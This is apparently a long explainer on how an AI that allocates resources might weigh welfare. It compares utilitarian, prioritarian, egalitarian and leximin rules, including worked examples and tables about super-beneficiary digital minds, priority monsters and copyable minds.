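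An AI that sets policies for large numbers of people would face this often. Suppose it must choose one treatment for a million patients. The safe treatment leaves each patient with a welfare of 40, and the risky one leaves half of them at 100 and half at 0, depending on a gene that nobody has tested for. If the AI applies its weights to each patient's expected welfare, it chooses the risky treatment, and it has a reason not to test for the gene, because the results would make it choose the safe one.

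Weighting each person's expected welfare also favours a fair lottery. Giving Joan an indivisible benefit worth 100 and leaving Karl at 0 scores 10, while tossing a coin for the benefit scores 14.1. Many people think the coin toss is fairer. But after Joan wins, the AI faces the same two scores, so it will favour tossing again unless it takes account of the chance Karl has already had.

Putting the weights on final welfare avoids these reversals, but it can make the AI reject an option that improves everyone's prospects. The AI would still refuse patients the risky drug if it worked either for all of them or for none, even though it then couldn't leave some worse off than others. This seems particularly awkward for an objective built from what people would want. Weighting final welfare breaks premise 3 of Harsanyi's theorem, while weighting expected welfare respects individual prospects but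 breaks premise 1.

### Separate persons

The main argument for giving extra weight to the worse off is that one person's gain does not make up for another person's loss. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation today for better health next year, because the same person suffers the pain and enjoys the health. John Rawls thought that utilitarians extend this reasoning from one person to a whole society, where some people bear the losses and others receive the gains. He concludes, in a passage quoted by Otsuka and Voorhoeve, that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nagel similarly objects that settling competing claims by adding them up treats them as though they all came from one individual, who could set the losses against the gains.

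McCarthy answers that Rawls was criticising a particular argument for utilitarianism, in which an impartial spectator takes on everyone's desires as if they belonged to one person. Harsanyi's theorem has no such spectator. It takes each person's ranking separately and derives the sum from premises about risk and agreement. This is a good answer to Rawls's account of where the sum comes from, but a weaker answer to the person who loses out, who may not care which argument led to the policy.

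On Parfit's priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. In his example, we can help one of two strangers. We can raise Tom, who is very badly off, from 10 to 20, or Ted, who is very well off, from 80 to 91. Ted would gain slightly more, but Parfit thinks we have a stronger reason to help Tom because Tom is at such a low level. He grants that the utilitarian view is plausible, since it is natural to think that a given amount of suffering is equally bad whoever suffers it, but he thinks the view is false in cases like this one.

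Parfit also describes two hells. In the first, fifteen people each spend a hundred years in agony. In the second, a billion people each spend one minute in agony. The second contains more suffering, roughly 1,900 years against 1,500, but Parfit is confident that the first is worse. Prioritarians can agree, because each of the fifteen suffers more than fifty million times as long as anyone in the second hell. Egalitarians cannot explain the judgement by inequality, since everyone within each hell is equally badly off. But the example does not support prioritarianism alone, because the two hells have different populations, and anyone who compared average welfare would also call the first one worse.

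### Does priority forget that one life is one life?

In *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve (2009) used the separateness of persons to argue against priority. They imagined one child, Cathy, who has an even chance of turning out like either of Nagel's two children, healthy Ann or disabled Ben. In the city, her welfare will be 60 if she is healthy and 39 if she is disabled, for an expected welfare of 49.5. In the suburb, it will be 70 or 30, for an expected welfare of 50. If her parent chooses the suburb and Cathy becomes disabled, the parent can still tell her that it was the better bet for her. Nobody could say this to Ben, because he never had any chance of getting what the suburb gave Ann.

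A prioritarian who weights final welfare makes the same calculation for Cathy as for Ann and Ben, except that the probabilities halve both scores. Any γ above 0.166 therefore favours the city in both cases. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this is a mistake, because Cathy's possible gains and losses belong to one life, and when nobody else is involved it is reasonable to do whatever gives her the best prospects.

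Their other example is for people who would choose the safer option for Cathy. Denise and Edmund would each have 60 in the city. In the suburb, there is an even chance that one child has 70 + d and an even chance that one child has 50, with the other child at 60 in either case. In the first version, Denise is the one who could gain or lose. In the second, Denise could gain and Edmund could lose. Otsuka and Voorhoeve believe that for some values of d the move is justifiable only in the first version, because in the second Edmund would be taking a risk for Denise's benefit. If we add up the square roots of final welfare, the suburb becomes the better choice in both versions when d passes about 0.9, because the possible sets of final levels are identical. Otsuka and Voorhoeve also cite surveys in which people generally gave the worst off much more weight in conflicts between people than in one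 person's trade-offs, though one critic has disputed this reading of the evidence.

Prioritarians have several replies. Porter's *In Defence of the Priority View* (2012) treats priority as a plausible response to the separateness of persons. Priority may disregard the unity of a single life, but Porter does not think this straightforwardly counts against a view about distributive justice, which concerns how people fare in relation to different claims and burdens. An AI that followed this view would need another principle for choices that affect only one person.

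Parfit concedes less. In one case, either Tom is badly off and Ted is well off, or the reverse, with even odds. We can benefit whichever of them is badly off by 10, or whichever is well off by 11. Helping the well-off one gives each man a slightly larger expected gain, 5.5 rather than 5, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with Parfit that we should help the one who is badly off. If Ted is removed from the case, Tom's prospects stay the same, and he can make the same complaint if he turns out to be badly off and gets nothing. Parfit sees no reason why that complaint should be justified only when Ted is there. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think Ted's presence matters because somebody better off is then receiving help that Tom could have had. It is hard to see how either side could persuade the other, since they agree about everything that happens to Tom.

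In practice the two sides may often do the same thing. If most other people are at 50, helping Tom when he is at 10 reduces inequality between him and them, so an egalitarian has a reason to help him even without Ted. Otsuka and Voorhoeve ask us to set those other people aside, and they mainly dispute the prioritarian's explanation.

Parfit also thinks that if a patient would prefer the treatment with the better prospects, we should respect that preference, even if the other treatment would make the outcome better in prioritarian terms. Priority therefore has the most influence when we must choose for someone whose wishes we don't know. This considerably limits its role in an AI that works from idealised wishes, because the AI is supposed to estimate what each person would prefer.

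One kind of case seems to favour priority over equality. In *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2016) imagine a couple who will have one child, equally likely to be a girl or a boy. One option gives the child 60 either way, and the other gives a girl 40 and a boy 80. Expected welfare is 60 under both options, so adding up welfare ranks them equally. There will be no inequality between the girl and the boy, because only one of them will ever exist. But Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey think the first option is clearly better. Prioritarians can easily explain this, because on their view raising a girl from 40 to 60 counts for more than raising a boy from 60 to 80. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey argue that a more elaborate egalitarian view, which takes account of the prospects of people who might exist, does better across a wider range of cases. *Why It Matters That Some Are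 Worse Off Than Those Who Could Have Existed* (O'Brien 2026) discusses another case, from Otsuka, that prioritarians can explain and egalitarians seem unable to.

McCarthy has a more basic objection to priority, based on the doubt about what a unit of welfare is. Parfit's early lecture assumed a scale that had nothing to do with risk, and his 2012 article used the gamble scale. McCarthy doubts that prioritarians' intuition was tracking either scale if they found their central claim equally obvious both times. The gamble scale also comes from a fairly complicated mathematical construction, and it would be odd for people to have reliable intuitions about how to distribute its units.

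McCarthy therefore defines the priority view without using units of welfare. On this definition, prioritarians and utilitarians agree that two lotteries are equally good if each person faces the same prospect in both, and that it makes no difference which person ends up in which position. Their disagreement is clearest when there is only one person, because only utilitarians always rank lotteries by how good they are for that person. Cathy's case directly tests this difference, and McCarthy concludes that the priority view is false.

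### Levelling down

Egalitarians face an objection that the priority view was partly designed to avoid. Suppose some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind. If everyone became completely blind, the inequality would disappear. People who believe inequality is bad in itself must say this would be better in one way, although it would be worse for everybody. Prioritarians see nothing good in it, because it only reduces people's welfare.

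Egalitarians usually reply that an outcome can be better in one respect and still worse overall. In the city, where Ann has 60 and Ben has 39, lowering Ann to 39 removes the gap between them but reduces the Gini score from 177 to 156, because the lost welfare counts for more than the gain in equality. But if we score outcomes by average welfare minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and the multiple is above 1, lowering Ann to Ben's level raises the score. A designer who wanted an egalitarian objective would have to check whether its formula favours such changes.

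Parfit does not think the reply is enough, because a moral theory can reach the right verdict and still be wrong about what makes outcomes better. He also considers the idea that inequality is bad for worse-off people. On that view, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, a disaster among better-off people in America would have made life better for worse-off Europeans who had never heard of them. Parfit finds that incredible, though he considers the levelling-down objection as a whole forceful but not decisive. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept the objection's description of their view and do not find it embarrassing. They think it is clear that unfairness disappears when people become equally badly off, and that this is one good thing about an otherwise bad change.

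Egalitarians cannot answer McCarthy's version of the objection by distinguishing what is better in one respect from what is better overall. In the earlier gamble, two people have opposite luck, so one ends up with 100 and the other with 0. Under Gini weights, its equally-distributed equivalent is 25. If the two instead have the same luck and the prize is reduced to 60, both get 60 or both get 0. The equivalent rises to 30, so the Gini rule prefers this second gamble overall, even though each person's expected welfare has fallen from 50 to 30. McCarthy regards this as a decisive objection to egalitarianism. An egalitarian could answer that the first gamble is certain to leave one person with nothing while the other has plenty, which individual prospects don't show. That defence is reasonable, but it requires giving up the principle that whatever is better for everyone's prospects is better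 overall.

### The cost of each position

People who add welfare up must accept that 100 for one person and nothing for another is better than 49 each, even when it is known in advance who will get nothing. Harsanyi's argument supports them only if his premises hold for the overall ranking and his utilities are a fair measure of welfare. The same indifference to who receives the gains leads to the problem of super-beneficiaries, beings who could claim nearly everything because they gain so much from it.

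Prioritarians have to choose whether to weight expected welfare or final welfare. Parfit suggests putting some weight on each, which reduces both problems but removes neither. The combined view can still recommend what is worse for Cathy, and it gives same luck and opposite luck the same score, because each person's prospects and possible final levels are the same in both. Prioritarians also need a value for γ. Pakaslahti counts the arbitrariness of the weights as a general problem for prioritarianism, and Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, doubts that there could be precise differences between how well off people are, even in principle. If he is right, there is no exact value of γ to discover.

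Egalitarians can distinguish same luck from opposite luck, but Otsuka and Voorhoeve admit that looking only at final inequality doesn't distinguish the two versions of Denise and Edmund's case. They therefore count inequality in people's prospects as well as in their final welfare. This handles all of their examples, but it requires deciding how much each kind of inequality matters. An AI that followed this view would also sometimes have to reject a policy that gave everyone better prospects, because of how unequal their final welfare would be.

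## Dividing resources when some beings gain far more from them

Two beings can gain very different amounts of welfare from the same resources. The conversion rate, k, is the welfare a being gets from one unit of resources, and it already varies among humans. *The Ethics of Distribution* (Pummer 2013) describes a disabled child for whom $10,000 would buy only a tiny fraction of her medical supplies, and a Hollywood millionaire who gets a lot of pleasure from each further $10,000. If society consisted only of these two, maximising total welfare would mean giving nearly all the money to the millionaire. An AI that divides resources between humans and digital minds could face the same choice with much larger differences in k.

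### The utility monster

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Maximising total welfare would then seem to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw" (quoted in Shulman and Bostrom). Nozick found this unacceptable and used it as an argument against utilitarianism.

Pummer reaches the same conclusion in small steps. Everyone, including the monster, starts with a very large benefit. At each step, everybody else gives up a little and the monster gains enough to make the change look like an improvement. Anyone who accepts every step and thinks "better than" carries over from one step to the next must conclude that the monster should have everything. Some prioritarians can reject at least one step, because if the priority parameter γ is above 1, further gains to a being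 who is already very well off add at most a small fixed amount to the score, however large they are.

The utility monster could get its welfare from extremely intense pleasures, or from moderate ones that last for billions of years. Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times as much worth living as the best human life. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could greatly exceed us in several ways at once, and they call such minds "super-beneficiaries" because "monster" is insulting. They distinguish these minds from "super-patients", whose interests would count for more because of a higher moral status. They argue that the problem also arises for non-utilitarians, since on most reasonable views a being that benefits more from state aid or natural resources has a stronger claim to them, which leaves less for humans.

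### Nine paths to a higher conversion rate

Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds might get more welfare out of resources than humans do. The one that requires the fewest philosophical assumptions is their lower cost of living. Digital minds don't need housing or transport, and they don't suffer from disease, ageing or bad weather. If a digital life has any positive welfare, on whatever account of welfare, and costs less to sustain, the same resources produce more welfare. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence for the low cost beyond the likely fall in hardware prices.

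Reproductive capacity also matters on almost any account, because software is easy to copy. But copying changes the number of minds, and the same critic points out that a large population of digital minds could contain no efficient ones.

Another path is subjective speed. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than human neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than humans. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin note that such a mind might fit the experience of many lifetimes into a few hours. This speed raises k on any account that gives more welfare to a longer life of the same quality, if we measure length in experienced time. It raises k much less for a mind whose welfare consists in getting one particular thing it wants.

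The mind scale path depends on how welfare grows with the size of a mind. If welfare grows more slowly than the resources a mind needs, the most efficient minds are tiny, and if it grows faster, they are gigantic. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if there were something special about minds near our size. Even then, much of the human brain may add little welfare for the resources it uses. For example, a good deal of the cortex processes detailed visual information, yet blind people seem just as aware as anyone else. This path is compatible with several accounts of welfare, but it requires some link between a mind's size and either its awareness or its capacity to benefit.

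Two of the paths require pleasure to be at least part of welfare. Hedonic skew means spending more of one's time in good states. We evolved boredom and tolerance, which wear our pleasures down, but a designer could leave them out of an engineered mind. Hedonic range means having pleasures more intense than any human can feel. Shulman and Bostrom offer an evolutionary reason to think this is possible. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters as much, so natural selection favoured extreme pain more than extreme pleasure. Engineered minds might have pleasures as intense as the worst pain. The critic replies that a mind which never tires of a pleasure could get stuck repeating it. A hedonist might still call that a wonderful life, but someone who thinks a good life needs a balance of different goods would not.

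Preference theories suggest two more ways a mind could gain far more from the same resources. A designer could give it easily satisfied preferences, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. This doesn't require consciousness if a preference is just whatever best explains goal-directed behaviour, though some theorists count only wants that the being itself endorses. A designer could also give it stronger preferences, but strength is harder to establish because it requires a common scale for comparing wants across minds.

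The remaining path to superhuman welfare applies to objective-list theories and the view that welfare is flourishing. Digital minds could know more than any human, keep more and deeper friendships, and pursue elaborate projects without losing motivation. They could also start life with extensive moral knowledge and never do wrong. Shulman and Bostrom admit that it is less clear what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

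"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" concludes that mature technology would make super-beneficiaries, beings that gain far more welfare from resources than humans do, feasible on a wide range of popular theories of welfare. The paper's nine paths to creating such beings make this conclusion less dependent on any one theory, but all nine would fail if digital minds cannot have welfare.

### Forecasts of digital minds

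Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI researchers, forecasters and philosophers. They defined a digital mind as a computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, and asked only about minds that could have at least roughly as much welfare as a typical human. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 73% chance that they will exist at some point. The median estimate that they will exist by 2030 was 20%, rising to 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

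Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who take digital minds seriously. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger survey, from May 2024, of 582 AI researchers who had published at major conferences. Their median probability that some AI system already had subjective experience was 1%, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100, and their median probability that no AI system ever will was 10%. The mean for 2024 was about 12%, so a minority must have given much higher figures. The two surveys agree fairly well about the end of the century, although Dreksler and colleagues did not require the AI systems to have a human-sized capacity for welfare.

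Specialists in consciousness are also divided. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini draw on global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to the sharing of information across a mind, to argue that AI agents built on language models may already come close to meeting the conditions for it. Schwitzgebel stresses the uncertainty, and McClelland argues for agnosticism on principle. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), experts scored language models from 2024 on a list of indicators. A statistical model started from a probability of about one in six and used the average scores to estimate a probability of consciousness under each of several stances. Only six experts answered questions on every indicator.

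*AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently settle whether AI systems have subjective experience. If so, these figures measure what informed people believe, and agreement among those people is only weak evidence that they are right.

Caviola and Saad also asked about super-beneficiaries, which they defined as digital minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. Respondents were told to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, and to estimate what share of all digital welfare would belong to super-beneficiaries ten years later. The most common answer was zero and the median was 7.5%, but the average was 23%. Sceptics doubted that anyone would have a commercial reason to build such minds, or that welfare would keep pace with computing power. Others thought that even a few super-beneficiaries would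 account for almost all welfare. The question was about capacity per mind, so a mind that needs few resources but has an ordinary capacity for welfare would not have counted, even though it could have a very high k.

### Dividing 100 units

Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources to divide between one human and one super-beneficiary, both of whom already exist. The human has k = 1 and the super-beneficiary has k = 1,000, so h units give the human a welfare of h, and s units give the super-beneficiary a welfare of 1,000 × s. Neither has any other source of welfare, and for now there are no diminishing returns.

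Under the isoelastic family, a small gain in welfare counts for 1/w^γ when its recipient is at level w. An extra unit of resources for the human therefore adds h^(−γ) to the score. An extra unit for the super-beneficiary produces k units of welfare, each weighted by (ks)^(−γ), so it adds k^(1−γ)·s^(−γ). At the best division these two amounts must be equal, since otherwise moving some resources would raise the score. Setting them equal gives

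s / h = k^((1−γ)/γ).

With more than two beings, each one's share is proportional to its k^((1−γ)/γ) for any γ above zero. At γ = 0, the AI maximises total welfare, so each unit of resources goes wherever it produces the most welfare.

| Rule | Super-beneficiary's share | Human's welfare | Super-beneficiary's welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sum (γ = 0) | 100% | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
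| Priority, γ = 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.1 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Priority, γ = 1 | 50% | 50 | 50,000 | 50,050 |
| Priority, γ = 2 | 3.1% | 96.9 | 3,065 | 3,162 |
| Leximin | 0.1% | 99.9 | 99.9 | 199.8 |
| Gini weights (3 to 1) | 100% | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

Under priority, a high k means that the super-beneficiary gains more from each unit, which favours giving it resources, but also that it is better off, so its gains count for less. At γ = 1 these two effects cancel exactly. With k = 1,000, the score is log h + log(1,000s), which equals log h + log s + log 1,000, and the last term is the same whatever the AI does. The AI should therefore divide the resources equally, whatever the value of k.

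The division changes rapidly around γ = 1, with the super-beneficiary getting about 85% at γ = 0.8 and about 20% at γ = 1.25. In Nagel's case of the two children, Otsuka and Voorhoeve's figures favour moving the family to the city once γ is just above 0.166, a value that would leave the human here with less than a ten-trillionth of a unit. On Parfit's figures for the same case, the switch comes at about 1.88, which would give the super-beneficiary only about 4%. Someone who wants to give "some" priority to the worse off could therefore accept almost any division of the resources.

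Leximin equalises welfare because it gives each unit to whoever is worse off. The human needs a thousand times as many resources as the other being to reach any given level of welfare, so the human receives 99.9 of the 100 units. Total welfare is then about 200, whereas giving all the units to the other being would produce 100,000.

The Gini rule does not protect the human, even though it counts inequality against an outcome. With two beings, it gives the worse-off one's welfare a weight of 3 and the better-off one's a weight of 1. Once the super-beneficiary is ahead, giving it a unit of the human's resources subtracts 3 points from the total and adds 1,000. This stays true as the human gets poorer, because the weights depend only on rank. Priority with γ above zero instead gives the human a weight that rises without limit as the human's welfare approaches zero, so the human always keeps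 something, although it may be very little.

For two beings, the Gini rule gives everything to the more efficient one if k is above 3, and otherwise equalises their welfare. The threshold also depends on who else is present. If one super-beneficiary shares the resources with n humans, taking a little from each human loses n + 2 points per unit. With 900 humans the super-beneficiary gets everything, but with 1,000 everyone has equal welfare.

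Another egalitarian rule takes average welfare and subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation. When resources are divided between a human and a super-beneficiary with k = 1,000, this rule gives the human nothing if the multiple is below 0.998. If the multiple is above 1, the rule levels down: it ranks an outcome as better when the better-off being is made worse off, even if nobody gains. Only a very narrow range of multiples avoids both problems.

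### Diminishing returns to resources

So far we have assumed that each unit of resources adds as much welfare as the last. If returns diminish, even someone who only wants to maximise total welfare has a reason to share resources. The strength of that reason depends on what makes the super-beneficiary efficient at turning resources into welfare.

In the table below, the AI again divides 100 units to maximise total welfare. The human's welfare follows the same formula as the super-beneficiary's, but with k = 1.

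| Welfare from r units | Super-beneficiary's share | Human's resources |
|---|---|---|
| k·r | 100% | 0 |
| k·√r | 99.9999% | 0.0001 |
| √(k·r) | 99.9% | 0.1 |
| k·r/(r + 1) | 97.9% | 2.1 |
| k·r/(k·r + 1) | 3.1% | 96.9 |

Under k·√r, the super-beneficiary gets a thousand times as much welfare as a human from the same amount of resources. This function might suit a mind with far more intense pleasures. Under √(k·r), the super-beneficiary's resources go a thousand times as far, as they might if it had a very low cost of living, but it otherwise benefits just as a human would. The human gets a thousand times as many resources under √(k·r) as under k·√r, though still only a tenth of a unit.

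The last two formulas limit how much welfare each being can have. With k·r/(r + 1), the human's welfare can approach 1 and the super-beneficiary's can approach 1,000. The human gets 2.1 units, which is enough for 68% of the human maximum. If there were 10,000 units to divide, the human's share would be about 3%, enough for 99.7% of that maximum. So a human could live very well on a small share of a large enough supply. Shulman and Bostrom use this point to argue for a compromise between humans and digital minds.

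If welfare is k·r/(k·r + 1), both beings have a ceiling of 1. The super-beneficiary gets close to it after about three units and has little left to gain, so most of the resources go to the human. A mind whose only wish is that someone press a red button is an extreme case. It converts resources into welfare very efficiently until the button is pressed, but then has no further use for them, so a single such mind is a poor utility monster.

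Maximising the total sum leaves the human with something only if the super-beneficiary's returns diminish too. If only the human's returns diminished, the super-beneficiary would still gain 1,000 from every unit, while the human would gain at most 1. Shulman and Bostrom expect that paying for more speed would bring nearly proportional gains at first, with costs rising as hardware approaches the limits of technology. A fast digital mind could therefore keep benefiting from extra resources well beyond the point where a human would stop.

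### Priority monsters

The rules that protect humans from super-beneficiaries can also leave humans with very little when they share resources with beings that are badly off and hard to help. Suppose that the human with k = 1 now shares the 100 units with a being whose k is 0.001. The share formula depends only on the ratio between the two rates, so this being gets the same share that the human got when sharing with the super-beneficiary. At γ = 2 it receives 96.9 units and reaches a welfare of about 0.1, while the human is left with 3.1 units. Under leximin the human keeps only a tenth of a unit, whereas with all 100 units the human would have a welfare of 100.

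Pummer gives a more general argument using "priority monsters", beings who are extremely badly off because, for example, they might suffer for an extremely long time or more intensely than any human can. He asks whether it could be right to prevent a mild headache for such a being rather than many years of misery for Jane, who is very badly off by ordinary standards. Most people would help Jane, but Pummer argues that prioritarians will find it hard to agree.

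Pummer starts with a very large benefit for the person who is currently worst off. Each later option is a slightly smaller benefit for someone much worse off than the person before. Prioritarians accept that a smaller benefit to a worse-off person can matter more, and each comparison seems to be a clear example of this. In one of Pummer's cases, we can spare Alfred 365 days of pain, or spare Abby six minutes less than that. Both live in intense pain, but Abby's life is much longer and so much worse. It seems better to help Abby. If each option in the series is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive, then a trivial benefit for the priority monster at the end is better than the very large benefit at the start.

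Some of the formulas do have this result. Take the curve g(w) = −e^(−aw), which works for lives worse than nothing, with a = 0.1. Raising someone from −100 to −99.99 adds about 22 to the score. Raising someone from −10 to any higher level adds less than 2.72. An AI that used this curve would raise the first person by a hundredth of a unit rather than give the second the best possible life.

Adding welfare up avoids the problem of a smaller benefit outweighing a larger one. Leximin explicitly allows this, and Pummer finds the result absurd even without a utility monster, since the tiniest benefit to the worst off outweighs enormous benefits to any number of people who are only slightly better off.

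Pummer thinks that egalitarians face a similar series of steps, but supporters of the Gini rule do not have to accept them. With two people, the rule never gives the worse-off person's welfare more than three times the weight of the other's, so the weight does not increase if that person becomes even worse off. This cap is why the rule avoids the priority monster, and also why it failed to limit the super-beneficiary's share.

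The problem can also arise within one life. Suppose Anna has a 99.999% chance of a life as bad as the worst today and a 0.001% chance of a life that is unimaginably worse. We must choose now between a huge benefit that she receives only if she has the first life and a trivial benefit that she receives only if she has the second. A prioritarian who accepts all the steps may have to choose the trivial benefit, which is almost certain to do Anna no good. Pummer finds this even harder to believe than the original conclusion.

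### Limits on the weighting

The obvious reply is to limit how much extra weight anyone can receive, for example by capping the ratio between the heaviest and lightest weights. Suppose no unit of welfare can count for more than 100 times as much as another. A trivial benefit to a priority monster could then never outweigh a benefit more than 100 times as large to somebody else. But a super-beneficiary with k = 1,000 would again get everything if its returns did not diminish. Moving a unit of resources to it would reduce weighted welfare elsewhere by at most 100 times the lightest weight and add at least 1,000 times that weight.

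It seems better to keep the weight constant below some low level of welfare and let it fall above that level. For example, a unit of welfare could count as 1 for anyone at or below a level of 1, and as 1/w for anyone at a higher level w. The human and the super-beneficiary would still divide their 100 units equally, because both would be above a level of 1, where the rule is the same as γ = 1. For two people in misery, the AI would compare only how much each could gain, so Jane would get her years of relief.

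The drawback is how this view treats people below that level. The AI would help Alfred rather than Abby because he could gain six minutes more, no matter how much worse her life was. If one of two miserable beings converted resources into relief far more efficiently than the other, it would get everything until it reached the level where priority begins. The utility monster problem would return, although only among the badly off. Pummer thinks every version of priority that avoids the monster must reject at least one comparison as convincing as those that made priority attractive. The comparison between Alfred and Abby is an example, but most people will probably find it easier to give up than the judgement about Jane.

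Other limits work less well. One could give no extra weight to trivial benefits, such as relief from a headache. But Pummer compares two priority monsters, one far worse off than the other. Relief from a week of intense pain is not trivial, and the same kind of series suggests that a week of relief for the worse-off monster matters more than any benefit to the other.

One could also measure how badly off people are by their average welfare over time, so that a long life of suffering would count as no worse than a short, equally intense one. But then a person who had spent one year in hell would have priority over someone who had spent 10,000 years in a very slightly milder hell. Averaging would also not help with a being whose suffering was extremely intense.

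Others deny that lives can be indefinitely bad. Pummer replies that one more day in hell always makes a life worse. An AI could refuse to create such beings, but it would still have to decide what to do if they already existed.

Pummer claims only that priority and equality are less plausible than the sum in this one respect. He grants that the sum has faults too. For example, if we can give a large benefit to someone badly off, or the same benefit plus the pleasure of one lick of a lollipop to someone very well off, the sum favours giving it to the person who is very well off.

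### Where the conversion rate comes from

These examples all depend on k, which nobody can measure just by inspecting a machine. Choosing a value for k requires an account of welfare and a common scale for humans and digital minds.

The rules differ in how sensitive they are to errors in k. When returns do not diminish, an AI that adds welfare up needs to know only who has the higher rate, since it gives a digital mind everything at k = 1.01 and nothing at k = 0.99. At γ = 0.5 the ratio of the two shares equals k, and at γ = 2 it is one over the square root of k. At γ = 1 the division doesn't depend on k at all, which is a considerable advantage if we are unlikely to be able to measure k.

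One response is to choose a scale on which no being's preferences can be stronger than another's. Suppose that the human's welfare can range from 0 to 100 and the digital mind's from 0 to 100,000, depending on who gets the resources. Dividing each figure by its own maximum makes both range from 0 to 1, so each unit of resources is worth 0.01 to either of them. The sum of welfare is then the same however the resources are divided, and every prioritarian rule with γ above zero recommends an equal division, but only because the chosen scale rules out super-beneficiaries.

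Normalising welfare stops beings from getting more resources because their preferences are stronger, but not because their preferences take fewer resources to satisfy. If a digital mind needs only one unit to satisfy everything it wants, that unit raises its normalised welfare from 0 to 1, while it would raise the human's by only 0.01. To maximise the total, the digital mind should get the first unit and the human the other 99.

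Giving every agent equal say has problems besides letting a thermostat count as much as a complex mind. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the method ignores emotion and the other signs we ordinarily use to judge how much someone wants something. It also gives the powerful no more weight than the powerless, so powerful agents with good alternatives may refuse to cooperate.

Weights set by bargaining power would fix the last of these. A super-beneficiary would get no more than its power allowed, however much it could gain. But if the digital minds became more powerful than we are, the same method would favour them.

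People have proposed similar treatment for pleasure and pain. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* suggests that all minds capable of conscious pleasure may have the same maximum intensity. If so, hedonic range could not make anyone a super-beneficiary, though speed and a better balance of pleasure over pain still could. A commenter on the piece raises a difficulty for such normalisation. One being's worst suffering might be 20 times as intense as its greatest pleasure, and another's might be 40 times as intense. If we equalise their greatest pleasures, the second being can suffer twice as much. If we equalise the whole range from worst to best, the first being's greatest pleasure counts for nearly twice as much as the second's. Neither choice is obviously correct, and each gives a different k.

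The same commenter suggests a more promising method for some digital minds. We could start with a digital copy of a human brain and make a series of changes, each of which clearly intensified its experiences. Comparing the mind before and after each change might justify saying that the final version had more welfare than the original. This would establish that k was higher, but we might still not know how much higher. The method would also be little use for minds built on entirely different principles.

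The super-beneficiary may also have no welfare at all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that it has k = 1,000 and an 80% chance that it has no welfare, and that the AI maximises its expected score. Under priority applied to final welfare, the super-beneficiary's share would fall to 97.6% at γ = 0.5, 16.7% at γ = 1 and 1.4% at γ = 2. Under the total sum, it would still get everything, because its expected gain from each unit would be 200 and the human's would be 1. This would remain true as long as its chance of having welfare was above one in a thousand.

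## When minds can be copied

Giving less weight to the well-off can protect a human from one super-beneficiary. But software is easy to copy, and Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could multiply exponentially, or faster, until a limit such as a shortage of hardware stops them. An AI might then have to divide resources between a few humans and an enormous number of digital minds, and also decide how many digital minds there should be.

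### One human among many copies

Suppose the human with k = 1 shares the 100 units with m copies of the super-beneficiary with k = 1,000. All already exist, each counts as a separate being, and returns don't diminish. At γ = 1, every mind gets the same amount of resources whatever its conversion rate, so the human's share is 1/(1 + m). The human gets half the resources with one copy and about a thousandth with a thousand.

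More generally, each copy gets k^((1−γ)/γ) times as much as the human. This multiple is small when γ is above 1, but the AI has to provide it to each of the m copies.

| Rule | Human's share, 1 copy | 1,000 copies | 1 million copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority, γ = 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Priority, γ = 2 | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0.003% |
| Leximin | 99.9% | 50% | 0.1% |

Under leximin, the human always gets a thousand times as much as any one copy. With a million copies, the human still gets a tenth of a unit.

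Under the Gini rule, the extra weight on humans shrinks much sooner as copies multiply. Suppose that copies make up a fraction p of a population of n and that each is better off than every human. The copies' weights are the odd numbers from 1 to 2pn − 1, which average pn, while the humans' weights average (1 + p)n. A human's average weight is therefore (1 + p)/p times a copy's. The ratio is 1,001 when one being in a thousand is a copy and 3 when half are, and it falls towards 2 as copies become nearly the whole population.

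Moving resources from humans to copies raises the score whenever k is greater than this ratio. For a thousand humans and one super-beneficiary with k = 1,000, the ratio is 1,002, so the move does not raise the score. If someone makes a second copy, the ratio drops to 502 and the two copies get everything. In a population made up almost entirely of copies, a digital mind would need to be only slightly more than twice as efficient as a human for the move to raise the score. A weighting that protects humans from one super-beneficiary may therefore do little to protect them from many.

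*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate individual and collective outweighing when they list rapid copying among the paths to super-beneficiaries. Outnumbering us would not make digital minds more efficient than we are, even as a group. The critic concedes that the passage on copying may just be in the wrong place.

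The distinction is correct, but copies can leave humans with a very small share of resources through numbers alone. At γ = 1, a human among a thousand copies gets a thousandth of the resources, even if the copies are only as efficient as the human or much less efficient.

Shulman and Bostrom imagine a state that pays humans and digital minds the same basic income. As digital minds multiply, the payment falls below what a human needs to survive. The critic replies that fairness doesn't require equal payments, since many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people object. A state could likewise pay humans more because they need more. This is close to what leximin does, and it would help for a while, but with enough copies, even a human payment a thousand times as large as each digital mind's would be too small.

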